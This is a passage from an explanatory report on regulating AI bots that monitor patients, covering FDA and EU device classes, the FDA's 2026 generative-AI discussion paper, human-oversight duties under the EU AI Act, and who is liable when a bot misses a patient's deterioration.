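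Any nurse on duty should be able to stop the bot, but more than one person should have to agree to restart it. Before it restarts, someone has to find the cause of the problem, repeat the tests it affects and correct the safety case. If the bot missed patients because a new scale reported weights in the wrong unit, the clinic would need to check every patient who had received that scale, including those with no alerts.

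## Regulation and responsibility for harm

Even a developer with a sound safety case usually needs a regulator or an authorised inspection body to accept the evidence before selling a bot whose software counts as a medical device. Whether the software counts depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do with a reading. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, compare this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory if sold for ice lollies but a medical device if sold for pressing down the tongue in an examination.

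### One bot in three versions

Suppose a company sells three versions of a bot for patients with heart failure. The first records home readings and displays them to a nurse. The second also scores each reading for urgency and alerts the nurse to the most urgent ones. The third advises the patient to take more or less of a prescribed diuretic.

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
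| Records | Not a device | Usually not a device |
| Scores | A device, unless it meets the conditions for decision support | Class IIa or IIb |
| Advises treatment | A device if it advises patients | Class IIa, IIb or III |

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, American law has excluded software that only stores, transfers or displays readings from the medical device rules. The exclusion does not apply if the maker intends the software to interpret the readings. Software that asks patients for readings can probably still be excluded. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), patient outreach may also fall outside the device rules.

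The scoring version might qualify for another exclusion in the same act, for software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must be for clinicians, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals from measuring equipment. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, one central test in the guidance is whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning independently, without relying primarily on its answer.

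A bot that adds up NEWS2 points from a nurse's own measurements should pass this test because she can redo the sum, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees probably would not. Sentinel is harder to classify. It gives reasons for its ratings, but a nurse who receives only the alerts cannot review its reasons for not sending one. The FDA would have good grounds to treat the absence of an alert as a recommendation, since the clinic relies on it to decide whom not to call, though the company could argue otherwise.

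In April 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a trained model that rates a patient's risk of sepsis. It is a class II device, the middle of three American risk classes. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model, which does similar work, without FDA authorisation.

The version that gives advice is a device because the exclusion does not cover advice to patients. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software in December 2025, with a clinician supervising it and a fixed protocol behind the conversation. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is similar enough to one already legally on sale. But MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Both reports could be right if UpDoc's product was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a language model that only handles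 the conversation.

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if changes in the vital signs could mean immediate danger. Marsfeldt and colleagues give a class IIb example that closely resembles a monitoring bot: an app that analyses the user's heartbeat, detects abnormalities and contacts clinicians. The scoring version might be in class IIa if it tracked daily weights at home, and in class IIb if it monitored blood oxygen on a ward.

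The version that gives advice is in class IIa by default because it informs treatment. It moves to class IIb if wrong advice could cause a patient's health to deteriorate seriously, and to class III if the advice could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong diuretic dose can do serious harm, so the company would find it hard to justify a class below IIb.

The class determines how much a maker has to prove. A company can certify its own class I software. From class IIa upwards it needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to inspect devices. Makers can avoid these requirements by presenting their product as general information. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots in September 2024. None had approval from European, American or Australian regulators, although 59%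 posed as medical experts such as doctors or nurses.

### The FDA's discussion paper

Generative AI blurs these categories because a chatbot can record a weight in one message and advise on a dose in the next. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA suggests rating each function on the two scales described in the first section, independence and possible harm. The paper is not policy, and the FDA states that the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

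Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the scale for harm, and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) similarly describes a system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when both have the same supervision.

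The FDA is also considering a higher harm rating for functions that measure something or process a signal, because users often can't check the result. Even a camera that only reports a patient's pulse could therefore face closer scrutiny. For tools that decide whether a patient needs care, the agency is considering the harm from both missed cases and unnecessary care, so a bot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

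The FDA's approach to testing draws on the way medicine assesses its own staff. Doctors take examinations and then practise under supervision, rather than being tested on every case they might meet. A bot would similarly undergo standard tests. Innolitics lists these under ten headings, including recognising emergencies, giving consistent answers on repeated runs, converting units and noticing implausible values. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as by testing the bot on old patient records, running it without using its output in care or, for some of the riskiest devices, conducting a randomized trial. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

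One proposed standard for monitoring bots is the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and another is the performance of a median clinician. The median clinician could be too low a standard, since individual clinicians in the Sentinel study missed 40% of emergencies.

Examinations may also be a weaker test of software than of people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, told the FDA that "competency" wrongly suggests general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when to pass a patient to a clinician. Results from the intensive-care benchmark RealICU support this view, as the best model had the medical knowledge but often misjudged which patients were getting worse.

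The Chamber supports the two scales as a guide to managing risk but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate the same bot differently. It also objects to treating every tool for patients as riskier. A tool that saves information for the patient's next appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells her to change a dose today.

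Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained which functions count as devices or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The company with three versions of a bot could therefore place each one on the grid and still not know what evidence to collect.

### Less proof before release, more checking after

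The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the standard tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that a study before release tests only one version of the software and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything.

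There is evidence against relaxing the early tests. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI devices. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. The finding would be more informative if it were compared with the share of untested devices among those not recalled.

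Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has reached patients. If an update doubled Sentinel's miss rate, a clinic with 1,000 readings a day could easily take a week to notice from its daily audit of 33 unflagged readings. By then the bot would have missed about 175 more urgent readings than the old version would have.

A manufacturer could notice the increase in misses much sooner by pooling the audits from 20 such clinics. It would expect about 24 misses a day before the update and 49 after it, a difference large enough to see in a day or two. The FDA has asked how manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians should divide the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Faster detection is a reason to require manufacturers to collect the results, though hospitals would still have to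 supply them.

The FDA is considering how to regulate updates, including those that a language-model supplier makes on its own. The options range from keeping internal records of a change to requiring FDA authorisation first. A bot's maker can already ask the agency to approve a list of planned changes, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify ahead of time. The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which model suppliers could confidentially describe their models and commit to announcing updates. A bot's maker could refer to the file in its application but would still have to prove that the bot is safe.

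The FDA may not be willing or able to accept monitoring after release in place of some of the evidence it requires beforehand. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks the agency may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says changes to the statute are almost certainly necessary.

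The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On 1 October 2026 it listed draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance on pulse oximeters is on the second-tier list. The AI guidance could still be delayed. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years after its 2021 action plan.

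### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including AI software in medical device class IIa or above. This would cover the scoring and advising versions of the bot if they use AI. A program that only applies limits written by people, such as the 3 kg rule, is probably not AI under the Act, though it may still be a medical device.

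Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

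A hospital where nurses can't overrule a score would have trouble meeting these duties. One that shows nurses only the alerts might also fall short, because they could not detect a rise in missed cases. Regularly auditing unflagged readings would be a sensible way to comply. But the Act does not specify how many cases an overseer must see or what share of errors she should catch, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained supervisor and give her 500 patients, too many to supervise effectively.

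These duties are due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. A bot already on sale by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and switching to a new language model might well count as such a change. The European Commission has also proposed loosening the medical device rules, so both the device classes and the AI Act's role could change again.

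The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates medical software under rules from 2002, based on European directives that the EU has since replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. The British regulator, the MHRA, plans to move much software into higher risk classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties in Great Britain to track and report harm after release. A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising on new rules for AI in health care.

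### Who answers for a missed deterioration

Suppose the scoring version rates the heart-failure patient's 3.2 kg weight gain as harmless. Nobody calls her, and three days later she is in intensive care. She could try to hold the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer responsible.

To win a negligence claim against the nurse, the patient generally has to show that she fell below the standard of a reasonable professional and that this caused the harm. This would be difficult because she never saw the reading. The patient's claim would be stronger if she had ignored an alert or skipped an audit that was part of her job.

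The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault for its own decisions if it bought the bot without testing it, set the alert threshold too high or left nobody to check unflagged readings. The patient's best claim may be over these decisions, because managers made them before she became ill.

A claim against the manufacturer is about a defect in the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a class III device blocks most state-law claims over its design. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally lack this protection, so makers of most monitoring bots could face claims over design. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that the confusing design of hospital ordering software had contributed to a patient's injury.

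Contracts can shift the cost back to the hospital. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Koppel and Kreda described agreements that protected software companies even when their products contributed to harm. Such clauses don't normally stop a patient from suing the company, but they can determine who eventually pays.

European patients will have an easier route to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Claims against the hospital still depend on each country's law, since the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

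No court appears to have decided a case in which a language-model bot missed a patient's deterioration. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how such a case might go. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when software had flagged the bleed, compared with half when the software had missed it too.

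If real juries reason the same way, a nurse takes a greater legal risk by dismissing an alert than by missing a case that the bot also missed. This gives her a reason to confirm every alert, including the many false ones she is supposed to filter out.

### The argument over blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator instead protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame for a system they had little control over. A nurse who formally supervises a bot but sees only its alerts fits this description.

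Courts have punished individual clinicians in cases where the hospital's systems had also failed. In 2017 the Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught overrode a safeguard on an automated drug cabinet, took out the wrong drug and gave it to a patient, who died. She said overrides were routine at the hospital. Prosecutors pointed to several warnings she had missed. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, but prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

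The English case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, is closer to a missed deterioration. A six-year-old boy in her care died of sepsis in 2011, on a day when a computer failure delayed test results and she was covering for absent colleagues. A jury convicted her of manslaughter in 2015. The medical regulator then went to court and had her struck off, but the Court of Appeal reversed that penalty in 2018. Both cases show why a nurse might hesitate to accept responsibility for a bot's decisions, although neither involved a monitoring bot and both clinicians had made serious mistakes of their own.

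Some argue that holding clinicians personally responsible protects patients. A nurse who could lose her licence has a strong reason to recheck a doubtful rating, and her professional duty gives her grounds to refuse when a manager tells her to rely on a tool she thinks is unsafe. If clinicians could blame the software, patients might be left with nobody who accepts a duty to act. Some lawmakers take this view. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates.

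This is a good argument for holding clinicians responsible for decisions they can see and change. It does not justify blaming a nurse for a reading that the hospital arranged for her not to see. Holding her responsible for the alerts she handles, and the hospital for staffing and audits, would keep most of the protection and remove much of the unfairness. The manufacturer would be responsible for a wrong rating based on a correct record.

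Some companies could accept liability for their systems' failures. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous AI should take responsibility for its failures and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, has agreed to do so. The software's task is simpler than monitoring because each examination produces one answer. When a monitored patient is harmed, the manufacturer may argue that a scale was faulty or that a nurse called too late. A hospital that wants the manufacturer to accept liability should therefore record every reading, rating, alert and response, including ratings that nobody saw at the time.
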